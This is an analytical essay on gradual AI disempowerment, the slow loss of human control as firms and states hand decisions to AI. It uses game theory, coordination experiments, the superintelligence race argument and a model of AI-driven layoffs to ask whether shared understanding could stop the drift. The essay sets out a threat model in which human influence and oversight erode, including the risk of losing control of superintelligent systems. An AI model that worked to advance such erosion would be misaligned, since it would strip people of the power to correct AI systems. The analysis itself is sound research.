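# Why shared understanding of gradual AI disempowerment may not stop it, and whether AI tools for commitment, verification and bargaining could help

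## The drift, and the difference between seeing it and stopping it

Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as people, firms and governments hand work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI). Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* as an alternative to the more familiar scenario in which an AI system seizes control abruptly. In their account, the loss can happen without any AI system planning it. A company lets software choose its suppliers, a ministry lets it draft regulations, a lonely person comes to prefer talking to it, and each has a decent reason. The drift, as the process is called here, is the sum of such decisions.

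Kulveit and colleagues consider the obvious objection that people would see this coming and stop, and they answer "Not necessarily." Much depends on why people might not stop. They may not know what is happening, or they may know and still have reason to carry on.

### Why institutions have served people so far

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that two kinds of pressure keep large social systems giving people roughly what they want. People apply the first deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. The second is unintended. Firms, governments and cultural traditions have all depended on human labour and thought, so none of them could neglect people too badly for too long. This unintended pressure is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

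The mechanism is easiest to see in the economy. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of gross domestic product, and payments for labour have stayed near 60% for over a century. Firms therefore sell mostly to people, and people can afford to buy mostly because firms need their work. If AI does that work instead, households lose their wages and, unless governments redistribute on an unprecedented scale, the purchasing power that gave firms a reason to serve them. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer in absolute terms but have less say in economic decisions. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

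Governments have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and on one historical account this need pushed states toward more inclusive institutions. The main evidence for what happens when the need weakens comes from rentier states, where the government relies on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people, and so can listen to them less. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would be in a similar position. Automated police and armies would remove another check, because human police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. Harmful ideas and customs have also faced a limit, because they spread only through people, so a creed that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on songs, arguments and ideologies would weaken that limit.

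Kulveit and colleagues doubt that a healthy system would correct a failing one, and redistribution is their best example. Suppose the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Households can buy things again, but they now depend more on the state, which has less reason to heed them because it no longer relies on their taxes.

This argument rests on incentives and historical parallels, not on measurements. Rentier states still need human soldiers and officials, so they are only a weak example of the condition that worries Kulveit and colleagues. Their paper also lists indicators, such as the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. Someone would have to start tracking these before anyone could say how far the drift has gone.

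### Why the drift might continue in full view

The paper gives two separate reasons for pessimism. The one it raises more often is local incentives. Companies that keep strict human oversight would probably be at a disadvantage against companies that cede control, and countries that rely on people for defence or economic planning would lose ground to countries that do not. Those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not." The same incentives weaken the remedies. Rules that limit the role of AI give up some of its benefits, and the more they give up, the more a company gains by evading them. A country that adopts such rules unilaterally may only ensure that the most powerful economies belong to states whose people have the least say.

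The other reason is that people might lose the ability to act together against the drift while they are still arguing over whether to stop it. Strikes lose force when an employer can use AI workers instead. Companies that profit from automation can spend the profits on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. Governments gain new ways to influence what citizens think and do, which may make it harder for citizens to coordinate. A capable enough security service could also predict protests and shut them down.

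*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, had already described a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which states that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano also thought that people might broadly understand the danger from influence-seeking AI systems and still fail to respond until a clear warning came.

Kulveit and colleagues allow that some people may not see the shift in power. Rapid growth could mask it, and they expect some of the harms to be hard even to conceptualise in advance. That ignorance alone could explain inaction, so to find out whether anything else would prevent people from acting, we have to assume that everyone understands what is happening.

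A party restrains when it limits its own handover to AI, and proceeds when it continues that handover. The claim examined here is that the drift can continue even if all parties know about it, agree that it is bad, and would prefer that all restrain rather than that all proceed. Some critics doubt that this would happen to people who each had a capable AI adviser loyal to them.

Olson (1965) described the general form of this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*. Olson argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on a shared interest unless somebody coerces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing, "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good." Social scientists call this a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than they could be. Olson made a partial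 exception for small groups, whose members make some voluntary effort, though usually too little. The exception has some bearing on AI, since a handful of companies build the most advanced systems while millions of firms and households decide how much to hand over to those systems.

### Two games

Whether agreement helps depends on the payoffs. Suppose two competing firms, A and B, can each restrain, keeping people in charge of hiring, purchasing and investment, or proceed, letting AI take over those decisions. In the illustrative payoffs below, higher is better and A's payoff comes first. Each number covers everything the firm's owners care about, including their dislike of the drift.

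The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A proceeds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 5 by proceeding. If B proceeds, A gets 0 by restraining and 1 by proceeding. A does better by proceeding in both cases, so proceeding is a dominant strategy, a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. The same is true for B, so both proceed and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by both restraining.

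A needs no beliefs about B to conclude that proceeding is better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument requires only that each player know their own payoffs. Learning everything about B's fears and intentions would not change which option is better for A. Trusting B to restrain even makes proceeding more attractive. If *p* is A's estimate of the probability that B will restrain, then restraining is worth 3*p* to A on average, and proceeding is worth 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. The advantage of proceeding is therefore *p* + 1, which rises from 1 point when A is sure that B will proceed to 2 points when A is sure that B will restrain.

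Now change one number, the payoff to a firm that proceeds alone, from 5 to 2. Perhaps customers avoid a firm that automates when its rival has not. The result is an assurance game:

| | B restrains | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A proceeds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better to match B's choice. If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 2 by proceeding, and if B proceeds, A gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by restraining. Neither choice is dominant, and there are two stable outcomes, both firms restraining and both proceeding, because neither firm gains by switching alone. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after a passage in Rousseau, because two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt*, allows for a variant in which a lone hare hunter does slightly better than each of two hare hunters, because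 nobody competes for the hares. The table follows this variant, since a firm gets 2 by proceeding alone and 1 when both proceed.

Here A's best choice depends on *p*, how likely A thinks B is to restrain. Restraining is worth 3*p* and proceeding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which equals *p* + 1. Restraining is therefore better once *p* exceeds one half, so news about B can change what A does.

It is hard to tell which game describes the drift. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company with strict oversight loses to rivals without it. That company is the lone restrainer, who gets 0 in both tables. The tables differ only in the payoff to the lone proceeder, the party that carries on while everyone else holds back. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, lists dominance among five conditions for a lasting coordination failure and argues that AI development meets all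 five. This is plausible for firms that compete on cost, because a company that automates while its rivals refrain should do very well. It seems less plausible for a patient who would happily keep seeing a human doctor as long as enough others did so to keep human doctors in practice.

Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with an example in which an outsider would find it nearly impossible to tell the two games apart. Ice hockey players mostly went without helmets then. One player told *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but added, "But I don't-because the other guys don't." He said that if the league required helmets, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) adds that players voting in secret almost always favoured such a rule. Some players feared ridicule, and others believed that a helmet would make them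 play worse. If ridicule is the only obstacle, this is an assurance game, and nobody would want to take their helmet off once everyone wore one. If playing without a helmet gives a real advantage, a player would still gain by taking it off, so general agreement that helmets are sensible does not solve the problem.

Numbers like these can also mislead if they are read as money. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) separated external payoffs from what people value overall, which may include conscience, social norms and the welfare of others. After surveying experiments, Dawes hypothesized that people cooperate when they have thought the dilemma through and have some reason to believe that others will not defect. Understanding can therefore matter, because it brings moral concerns to bear and so changes the payoffs in the sense used here. A manager who would feel bad enough about exploiting a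 rival's restraint to value the 5 at only 2 is playing the assurance game. It is less clear whether firms have room for such scruples. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about displacement, less scrupulous firms will tend to displace scrupulous ones.

### Commons, externalities and races

Real cases usually involve many parties. A commons is a resource that many can use and none controls. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) popularized the example of herdsmen who share a pasture. Each keeps the whole gain from adding an animal but bears only part of the cost of overgrazing. In Dawes's numerical version, ten bulls weigh 1,000 pounds each, and adding an eleventh reduces every animal to 900. A herdsman with one bull who adds the eleventh now owns 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the total weight of the herd falls from 10,000 pounds to 9,900.

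The other nine herdsmen have lost 900 pounds between them. Economists call that loss an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A firm that replaces its staff with AI creates one too. The firm keeps the savings on wages, while the state comes to depend slightly less on working taxpayers, which affects every citizen, including those who never dealt with the firm.

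Success in a race depends on position relative to rivals, so each party's advance gives the others a reason to advance. Two states might each hand military planning to AI for fear that the other will plan faster. Neither ends up ahead, and both have less human control over their forces. Hardin began the same essay with a nuclear example from J. B. Wiesner and H. F. York, who saw both sides in the arms race gaining military power and losing security.

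### What a well-understood problem can still lack

Parties that understand the drift perfectly may still not trust one another to hold back, which is the only obstacle in the assurance game. A thinks B is less than 50% likely to hold back, so A proceeds. B reasons the same way, and each gets a payoff of 1 when both could have had 3. Evidence of each other's intentions could persuade them to hold back, especially if it were common knowledge, so that each knew the other had it too.

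In the prisoner's dilemma, confidence that the other firm will hold back does not help, because neither firm has an incentive to hold back itself, so the payoffs have to change. A penalty of more than 2 points on any firm that proceeds would be enough. Proceeding alone would then pay less than the 3 points from mutual restraint, down from 5, and proceeding alongside the other firm would pay less than the 0 points from restraint alone, down from 1. Restraint would become the dominant strategy.

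Without an outside authority to impose that penalty, the firms could promise each other to show restraint, but they would need a way to bind themselves. Each still gains 2 points by breaking the promise if the other keeps it. Each can foresee that the other has this incentive, so a promise alone would not change what they do.

They would also need a way to check, because a penalty deters only if somebody can tell that a firm has proceeded, and much of the handover to AI happens where outsiders can't see it. To an outsider, a manager who weighs an AI system's recommendation looks much the same as one who approves whatever it recommends.

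## What shared knowledge can fix

In the assurance game, the two firms can both restrain without a penalty or an inspector. Firm A does better to restrain when *p*, its estimate of the chance that B will restrain, exceeds one half. Suppose A's estimate starts at 40%. Restraining is then worth 1.2 and proceeding 1.4, so A proceeds. If A learns something about B that raises the estimate to 60%, restraining is worth 1.8 and proceeding 1.6, so A restrains, even though the game's payoffs have not changed.

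Shared knowledge encourages restraint only when a firm learns that its rival is more willing to hold back than it had believed. A firm that had overestimated its rival's willingness would stop holding back once it learned the truth.

### From private knowledge to common knowledge

Suppose the managers of A work out that the drift is harmful and that both firms would do better if both held back. As long as this knowledge is private, they have no reason to think that B has worked it out too, so they expect B to proceed, and they proceed themselves.

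Now suppose B's managers reach the same conclusion separately. Both sides know, but A does not know that B knows, so A behaves as before. Telling A that B knows helps only partly, because B may still think that A does not know and will proceed. B would then proceed too, and A can foresee this. Each extra layer of knowledge still leaves a doubt about the next one. Only common knowledge removes every such doubt, because then everyone knows the fact, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

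*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001), a book on how public ceremonies help people coordinate, gives an everyday example. Two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. One sees the other look up at the shout but cannot tell whether the other knows they both heard it, and so stays on the bus. If they had caught each other's eye, they would have got off.

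People seem to respond to the distinction. In an experiment described in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, participants chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and attempting a joint task that paid more, but only if their partner attempted it too. More participants attempted the joint task when a loudspeaker announced the payoffs to both partners than when a messenger told both, or when each partner found out separately.

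### The electronic mail game

The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) that firms can get very close to common knowledge and still fail to coordinate. The version here takes its payoffs from the assurance game and its starting odds from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*. Handing decisions to AI has a 51% chance of being harmless, in which case each firm does best to proceed whatever the other does. It has a 49% chance of being harmful, in which case the firms are in the assurance game.

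Only A finds out whether the handover is harmful. If it is, A's computer automatically emails B, B's computer confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each firm sees only how many messages its own computer has sent.

Suppose B has received no email. Either the handover is harmless, which had a 51% chance, or it is harmful and A's email was lost, which had a chance of about 0.5%. B is therefore about 99% sure that A has no reason to restrain, so B proceeds.

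Next, suppose A knows that the handover is harmful, has sent its email and has had no reply. Either the email got lost, which had a 1% chance, or it arrived and B's reply got lost, which had a 0.99% chance. The probability that B never received the email is therefore 50.25%, and we have just seen that B proceeds in that case. So the chance that B restrains is at most 49.75%, and A proceeds because this is just below one half.

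B faces the same calculation after receiving the email, replying and hearing nothing more. B's reply is slightly more likely than not to have gone missing, in which case A has no reply and proceeds. So B proceeds as well. The same reasoning applies to every longer exchange. After fifty confirmations, both firms know about the harm, know that the other knows, and so on through dozens of layers, but they still proceed. If A had announced the finding with B in the room, both could have shown restraint and earned 3.

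This result shouldn't be taken as a forecast, because it assumes that each firm is certain the other will follow every step of the reasoning. A manager who doubts that could sensibly restrain after two or three confirmations. The result also depends on the payoffs. If joint restraint were worth 10 instead of 3, A would need only a one-in-nine chance that B will restrain, so 49.75% would be ample. The example supports only the narrower conclusion that when the case for restraint is only moderately strong, small doubts about what the other side has understood can be enough to outweigh it.

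According to *Faulty Communication*, the problem persists in larger groups that meet in public but never all at once. AI companies that briefed one another in separate meetings could be left with doubts that a single meeting of all of them would settle.

### Why public events matter

On Chwe's account, this explains much of what ceremonies, rallies and big broadcasts are for. They deliver a message and let each member of the audience see that the others have received it. Apple launched the Macintosh with an advertisement during the 1984 Super Bowl, and Chwe points out that the computer was worth more to each buyer if many others bought one. Viewers learned about the machine and knew that millions of other people had just heard about it too.

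Chwe also gives an example of how a lack of shared knowledge can prevent protest. Egypt had long kept the price of a loaf of bread constant, and when Anwar Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots broke out. Later governments gradually made the loaves smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn flour. People could notice that their own loaves had shrunk, but they could not tell how many others had noticed, so there was no moment when a crowd would form.

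The drift is much more like the loaves than the price rise. When a law firm stops hiring juniors or a benefits office starts approving whatever the software recommends, the people nearby notice, but there is no day when everyone sees human influence fall. Regularly publishing the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues proposed could create such a day. The figures would be useful in themselves, and also because readers would know that everyone else had seen them.

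Common knowledge has some use even in the prisoner's dilemma, because it can help people set up penalties that would change the game. Chwe points out that people usually help punish a rule-breaker only if others will too, so punishment is itself a coordination problem.

### Misjudging what other people want

Everyone can know that the drift is harmful and still be wrong about how many others would act to stop it. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, used such errors to explain why some revolutions surprise almost everyone. People who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that appears unshakeable can therefore lose its support when even a trivial event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

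Suppose, for example, that ten employees all privately want their company to keep people in charge of hiring. One will say so regardless. Two will speak up once two colleagues have, and the other seven are waiting for three colleagues, four colleagues, and so on up to nine. The first employee speaks, nobody follows, and management concludes that only one person in ten objects to AI running hiring. Now suppose that one of the two who were waiting for two colleagues becomes slightly braver and needs only one. That employee speaks second, which prompts a third to speak, then a fourth, and eventually all ten, though none of them has changed their mind about who should run hiring.

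People can be very wrong about what the majority thinks. Chwe cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area did. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

The broadest evidence on a collective action problem comes from climate change. In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69% said yes. The interviewers also asked people to guess how many of 100 others in their country would say yes. The average guess was 43, and in every country the average was too low.

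Each additional percentage point in a respondent's guess went with a rise of 0.46 points in their own probability of being willing to pay. If the guess caused all of that rise, closing the 26-point gap would raise willingness by about 12 points. That estimate is probably too high, because people also tend to assume that others are like themselves. Saying yes to an interviewer also doesn't commit anyone to paying. But in a separate American sample, people who said they would pay 1% gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who said they would not, so the answers partly reflect real willingness. Still, some respondents may have been guessing what others would actually pay rather than what they would say, in which case the average guess of 43% may be more accurate than it looks.

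If people are just as wrong about one another's willingness to limit AI, correcting them would take little effort, and it could be enough for a patient who would happily stay with a human doctor if others did. It would do less for a firm whose rivals would take its customers if it automated less. The firm's managers might learn that their rivals share their unease about automation and still not know whether those rivals will hold back.

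### Thresholds, known and unknown

Knowledge about the danger itself can sometimes change people's incentives as well as correct their beliefs about others. If a group knows the point at which disaster strikes, and its members' combined effort is just enough to avoid it, then any one member who holds back may cause the disaster. Members then no longer gain by leaving the effort to others, which turns a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem.

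Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested how people respond to such a danger in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Students in groups of six received €40 each and had ten rounds in which to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. They had no chance to discuss a plan. If the account held less than €120 at the end, the members risked losing everything they had kept. Five of ten groups reached the target when the risk was 90%, one did when it was 50%, and none did when it was 10%. A student who paid a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. At the 90% risk, a student in a group that paid nothing would keep only €4 on average, so the five groups that failed at that risk gave up a lot of money.

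In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) let players communicate and varied what they knew about the threshold for avoiding a loss. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1, and every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the basic version, each member lost €15 if the group bought fewer than 150 chips.

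Without the threshold, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. A cheap chip costs its buyer 10 cents and returns 5, although the group as a whole gains 50. A known threshold of 150 chips makes buying 15 the selfish choice for each student, as long as the others do the same. If the other nine buy 15 each, the tenth can save €6 by buying none, but will lose more than €15 as a result.

In another version, a spinning wheel picked the threshold after everyone had paid, and any number from 100 to 200 was equally likely. A group can buy only 100 cheap chips in total, so every chip beyond that costs €1. Each extra chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to each member, and pays each member the usual 5 cents. The buyer therefore spends €1 to get 20 cents back, while the ten members together gain €2. This is a prisoner's dilemma again, even though everyone knows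 that a threshold exists.

Of the 20 groups that knew the threshold, 18 avoided disaster. In each of the two that failed, a single student had bought far fewer chips than promised. When the threshold was uncertain, disaster was certain for 16 of 20 groups and at least 80% likely for the other four. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, which ranged from €10 to €20 in some versions, made no significant difference.

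In both versions, each student announced a non-binding pledge before buying chips. With a known threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. With an uncertain threshold and a fixed loss, 82% bought fewer than they had pledged. Students had a selfish reason to keep their pledges only when the threshold was known.

Shared knowledge had to be very precise in Barrett and Dannenberg's *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. According to the summary by Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, 80% of groups avoided disaster when the threshold was known exactly, 40% did when it was known only to lie between 145 and 155, and none did when the range was 140 to 160.

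Hurlstone and colleagues then ran their own ten-round game, in which some groups received a warning halfway through. At first the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Narrowing that range to between $84 and $156 did little. When a warning narrowed it to between $108 and $132, seven of ten groups paid in at least the average threshold of $120, compared with three of ten groups that had no warning. With so few groups, that difference could be due to chance. Only two of the warned groups paid the $132 that would have made them safe.

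### Whether the drift has a threshold

Kulveit and colleagues give some reason to think that disempowerment has a point of no return. If people lose the power to strike, protest or vote out a government that ignores them, they may be unable to reverse their other losses. But nobody knows where that point lies. It probably differs between countries, and between an army and a labour market. Nobody can assume, as the students could, that every value between two limits is equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* describes an experiment in which uncertainty harmed cooperation most when players did not even know the odds.

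There may also be no threshold, with each handover removing a little more influence than the last. In *Negotiating to Avoid "Gradual" versus "Dangerous" Climate Change*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared their threshold games with a version that had no threshold. Groups bought an average of 49 chips without a threshold, 77 with an uncertain one and 151 with a known one. A vague warning of catastrophe therefore seems better than none, but much less effective than a warning that specifies the threshold.

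Smaller thresholds may be easier to find. A union could estimate how many of its members' jobs an employer can cover with AI before a strike no longer puts pressure on the employer. A health service could work out how many trainees it needs to preserve a human specialism. These thresholds would not stop the overall drift, but each would give some group a definite point to defend. The experiments suggest that such a point would need to be uncomfortably exact. They also involved students playing for small sums, not governments or companies with their own reasons to dispute the number.

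### An informed race to superintelligence

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states racing to build superintelligence are in an assurance game, though such states seem the least likely to be in one. Superintelligence here means AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Their argument accepts the premises of people who want the United States to race, which are that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this.

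Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, the race is dangerous even for the state in front. A rival that expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage has reason to attack the project before it is finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise warns that a race could make a Taiwan Strait crisis more likely to escalate to war. A system able to defeat every other military would also be a mortal danger to its makers if they lost control of it, and racing would leave them less time to prevent that. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their fellow citizens, which would conflict with the project's aim of defending democracy.

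A state that understood all this would prefer that nobody build superintelligence, and would build it only if it feared that a rival would. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. Their illustrative payoffs match the earlier assurance table except that joint restraint is worth 10 instead of 3. If *p* is the chance that the rival restrains, restraining is then worth 10*p* and proceeding is still worth *p* + 1, so a state should restrain if it thinks *p* is above one in nine. They therefore think inspections could work even if they were far from perfect. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

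The one-in-nine figure depends on the numbers chosen, and another example in the same paper is much less reassuring. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead, because a 10% risk is better than a 20% one. To hold back, it would have to be at least 90% sure that China would too. If the total danger of going ahead were 60%, 40% confidence would be enough.

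The argument needs governments to believe that winning the race would be very dangerous for the winner. Katzke and Futerman think it would be, because of the combined risks of war, tyranny at home and loss of control. A government that trusted its engineers and expected its rivals to back down could look at the same evidence and disagree. The argument also assumes that states want security above all. A state that valued dominance highly enough would prefer winning alone to mutual restraint, and would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. In some models, better information about a rival's progress makes competitors more reckless.

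By the paper's own reasoning, little of this carries over to gradual disempowerment. Katzke and Futerman expect arms control for AI in general to fail, because military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and both will be widespread. They also doubt that any state would gain a decisive advantage from AI that spreads gradually through the economy, and without that advantage, much of the danger that makes restraint attractive disappears. A firm that lets AI run its purchasing department has far less to fear from that decision than a government racing to superintelligence has to fear from its own project, because most of the influence lost through the firm's decision is lost by others.

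## What shared knowledge cannot fix: costs that fall on others

When most of the harm from a decision falls on other people, understanding that harm gives the decision-maker little reason to change course. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model this problem in *The AI Layoff Trap* for companies that replace their staff with AI. Laid-off workers are also customers, so layoffs reduce the spending that all the companies depend on. In the model, every company understands this but still automates more than is good for its own owners.

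### Firms that see the harm and cause it anyway

The model has *N* identical firms that sell the same product. Each firm starts with the same number of tasks, with one worker per task, and chooses what share *a* of them to hand to AI. A worker costs the wage *w* per task and AI costs *c*, so each automated task saves *s* = *w* − *c*. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. Once a firm has automated a share *a* of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs *ka*, where the friction *k* measures how quickly the tasks get harder.

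Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on what these firms sell. A laid-off worker recovers a fraction η of the lost wage through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on the firms' product by

ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w*.

The firms share that spending equally, so a firm that automates a task loses only ℓ/*N* in revenue. Its rivals lose the rest.

A firm keeps automating until the saving from the next task no longer exceeds the friction plus its own lost revenue, which happens when *s* = *ka* + ℓ/*N*. If the firms chose a single rate to maximise their total profit, they would count the whole loss ℓ instead. As long as the answers lie between 0 and 1, this gives:

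- each firm's own best rate: (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k*
- the best rate for all the firms jointly: (*s* − ℓ)/*k*
- the gap between them: ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*

The rivals' automation rates do not appear in the first formula. They affect how much a firm earns but not which rate is best for it, so the firm's best rate is a dominant strategy.

Suppose there are ten firms, the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3 per task, and *k* is 1. Workers spend half their income on the firms' product, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their wages. Each automated task then saves the firm 0.7 and reduces total demand by 0.35, but the firm itself loses only 0.035 of that demand. Each firm therefore automates 66.5% of its tasks, although 35% would be best for the firms jointly.

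A firm's gain per task, compared with a world where nobody automates, is *sa* − ℓ*ā* − ½*ka*², where *ā* is the average rate across all ten firms. The table gives one firm's gain.

| | The other nine automate 35% | The other nine automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|
| The firm automates 35% | 0.061 | −0.038 |
| The firm automates 66.5% | 0.111 | 0.012 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the others do, the firm gains about 0.05 by automating more. If it does so while the others hold back, its nine rivals together lose about 0.10, twice what it gains. When all ten automate more, each ends up with 0.012 instead of 0.061. Workers also lose, because their total income is 75.5% of its original level when the firms hold to 35% and 53.5% when they do not.

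No firm in this example lacks information. The managers would learn nothing new from a report on the dangers of mass layoffs, and a public meeting would only confirm that their rivals face the same temptation.

Competition makes the problem worse. A monopolist would bear all of the lost demand and automate only 35%. Two firms would each automate 52.5%, and with a very large number of firms the rate approaches 70%, twice the joint optimum. Cheaper AI raises the rate firms choose for themselves and the rate that is best for them jointly by the same amount, so the gap stays the same. AI that produces more output per task widens the gap because each firm also hopes to take customers from the others, though none gains market share when they all try.

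### Why agreeing is not enough

Suppose nine of the ten firms sign a binding agreement to maximise their joint profit. They account for the losses they inflict on one another but still ignore the loss to the tenth. In general, a coalition of *M* firms automates a share (*s* − *M*ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, which is 38.5% for nine firms. The tenth still automates 66.5%. Each member gains about 0.051 per task, and the outsider gains about 0.100. If the outsider joined, it would get 0.061 like everyone else, so it prefers to stay out. This is a participation problem, and any of the other nine could reason the same way.

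Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that even costless negotiation would fail. A firm that has promised to stop at 35% still gains by breaking its promise. Its rivals cannot see how it divides work between people and software, so they cannot write an enforceable contract on that division. Each firm also does too little damage to any one rival (about 0.011 per task in the example) to make a separate deal between the two worthwhile. And because companies cannot easily undo automation, retaliation against a firm that cheats would come too late to reverse the damage.

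This argument is convincing for promises that nobody enforces, but less so for contracts with penalties. If a contract heavily fined any firm that exceeded 35% automation, and took effect only if all ten firms signed, a firm that refused would get 0.012 instead of 0.061, so every firm would sign. The model excludes such a contract by assuming that firms cannot observe one another's automation, so the claim about costless negotiation depends on that assumption.

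Another proposal is to give every worker an AI agent that bargains on the worker's behalf. The agent could win severance pay, which would make layoffs more expensive and leave the worker with more to spend. In the example, a payment of 0.35 per task would halve the gap. Closing it entirely would take 0.7, which is all that the firm saves, and then no firm would automate. This bargaining can't directly address the rest of the harm, because that harm falls on the owners of rival firms, who are not in the negotiation.

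### Why a tax works in the model

A tax on each automated task, known as a Pigouvian tax, can make a firm pay for the damage it does to its rivals. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), or 0.315 in the example. With the tax, a firm saves 0.7 per task, pays 0.315 in tax and loses 0.035 in revenue, so it stops automating when friction reaches 0.35, which is the joint optimum. The tax works without trust or promises because each firm does what is best for itself once the tax is in place.

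Firms may still oppose the tax. In the example, if the government keeps the revenue, each firm pays about 0.110 per task in tax and ends up 0.049 below where it would be if nobody automated. With no restraint at all, it would end up 0.012 above that level. Firms do better with the tax than with no restraint only if the government returns more than half of the revenue to them, in payments that do not depend on how much each one automates.

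The tax authority also has to know what firms are automating, the very information that rivals are supposed to lack. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a government can demand payroll records and audit purchases. That may work for layoffs, but it would work less well for a company that keeps its managers and lets them approve whatever the software recommends. If only one country taxed automation, firms might also move it abroad.

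Some other policies do less in this model because they don't change the most profitable rate of automation. A tax on profits takes the same fraction of whatever a firm earns, and a universal basic income adds the same amount to demand whether or not a firm lays anyone off. Retraining and wage insurance do help, because they raise η, the share of lost wages that laid-off workers recover. Raising it from 30% to 65% would halve the gap. If laid-off workers moved into better-paid jobs, the externality would reverse and firms would automate too little.

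Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, criticizes the result on basic income in *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*. He points out that it follows directly from treating basic income as a constant, and argues that a basic income would also raise η by letting people retrain or hold out for a better job. This is possible, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas caution that their result does not cover every design. But the monthly payment alone replaces none of the lost wage, since the worker was already receiving it before the layoff. Santens cites a study of Alaska's annual dividend, which found no effect on overall employment. That is some evidence that people would not stop working, but it does not show that laid-off workers would find better-paid jobs.

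### How much depends on the assumptions

The example assumes that workers spend half their income on the products of the industry that employs them, which is not true of any ordinary industry. Former paralegals, for instance, spend almost nothing on legal services. If λ is 0.01 for law firms, a large number of them would automate 70% of their tasks acting separately and 69.3% acting together. Even if they could all agree, they would have almost no reason of their own to hold back, because nearly all of the loss would fall on the restaurants and shops where their staff used to spend money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that a one-sector model understates the harm, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. If so, such a model also understates how hard it would be to organise restraint, because an agreement would have to cover much of the economy.

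Another objection is that the money saved on wages does not vanish. Finviz quotes a commentator, MacDonell, who argued against a similar scenario that profits go to somebody who will probably spend them, and that the Federal Reserve could cut interest rates if demand fell. Owners in the basic model spend none of their profits on the firms' product, but in an extension they do. If they spent half their profits on it, as workers do with their wages, each firm in the example would automate 63.6% instead of 66.5%. The difference is small because friction uses up most of the saving on the last tasks a firm automates, which leaves little extra profit to spend. However, the model treats that friction and the fees for the AI as money that leaves the sector for good, while in reality somebody receives it and spends part of it.

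The claim that everybody loses is also less certain than the claim that firms automate more than is good for them. Output never falls in the basic model, so lower demand reduces prices, which benefits anyone still buying. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure gains and losses in money, and they acknowledge, when discussing more productive AI, that this understates consumers' gains.

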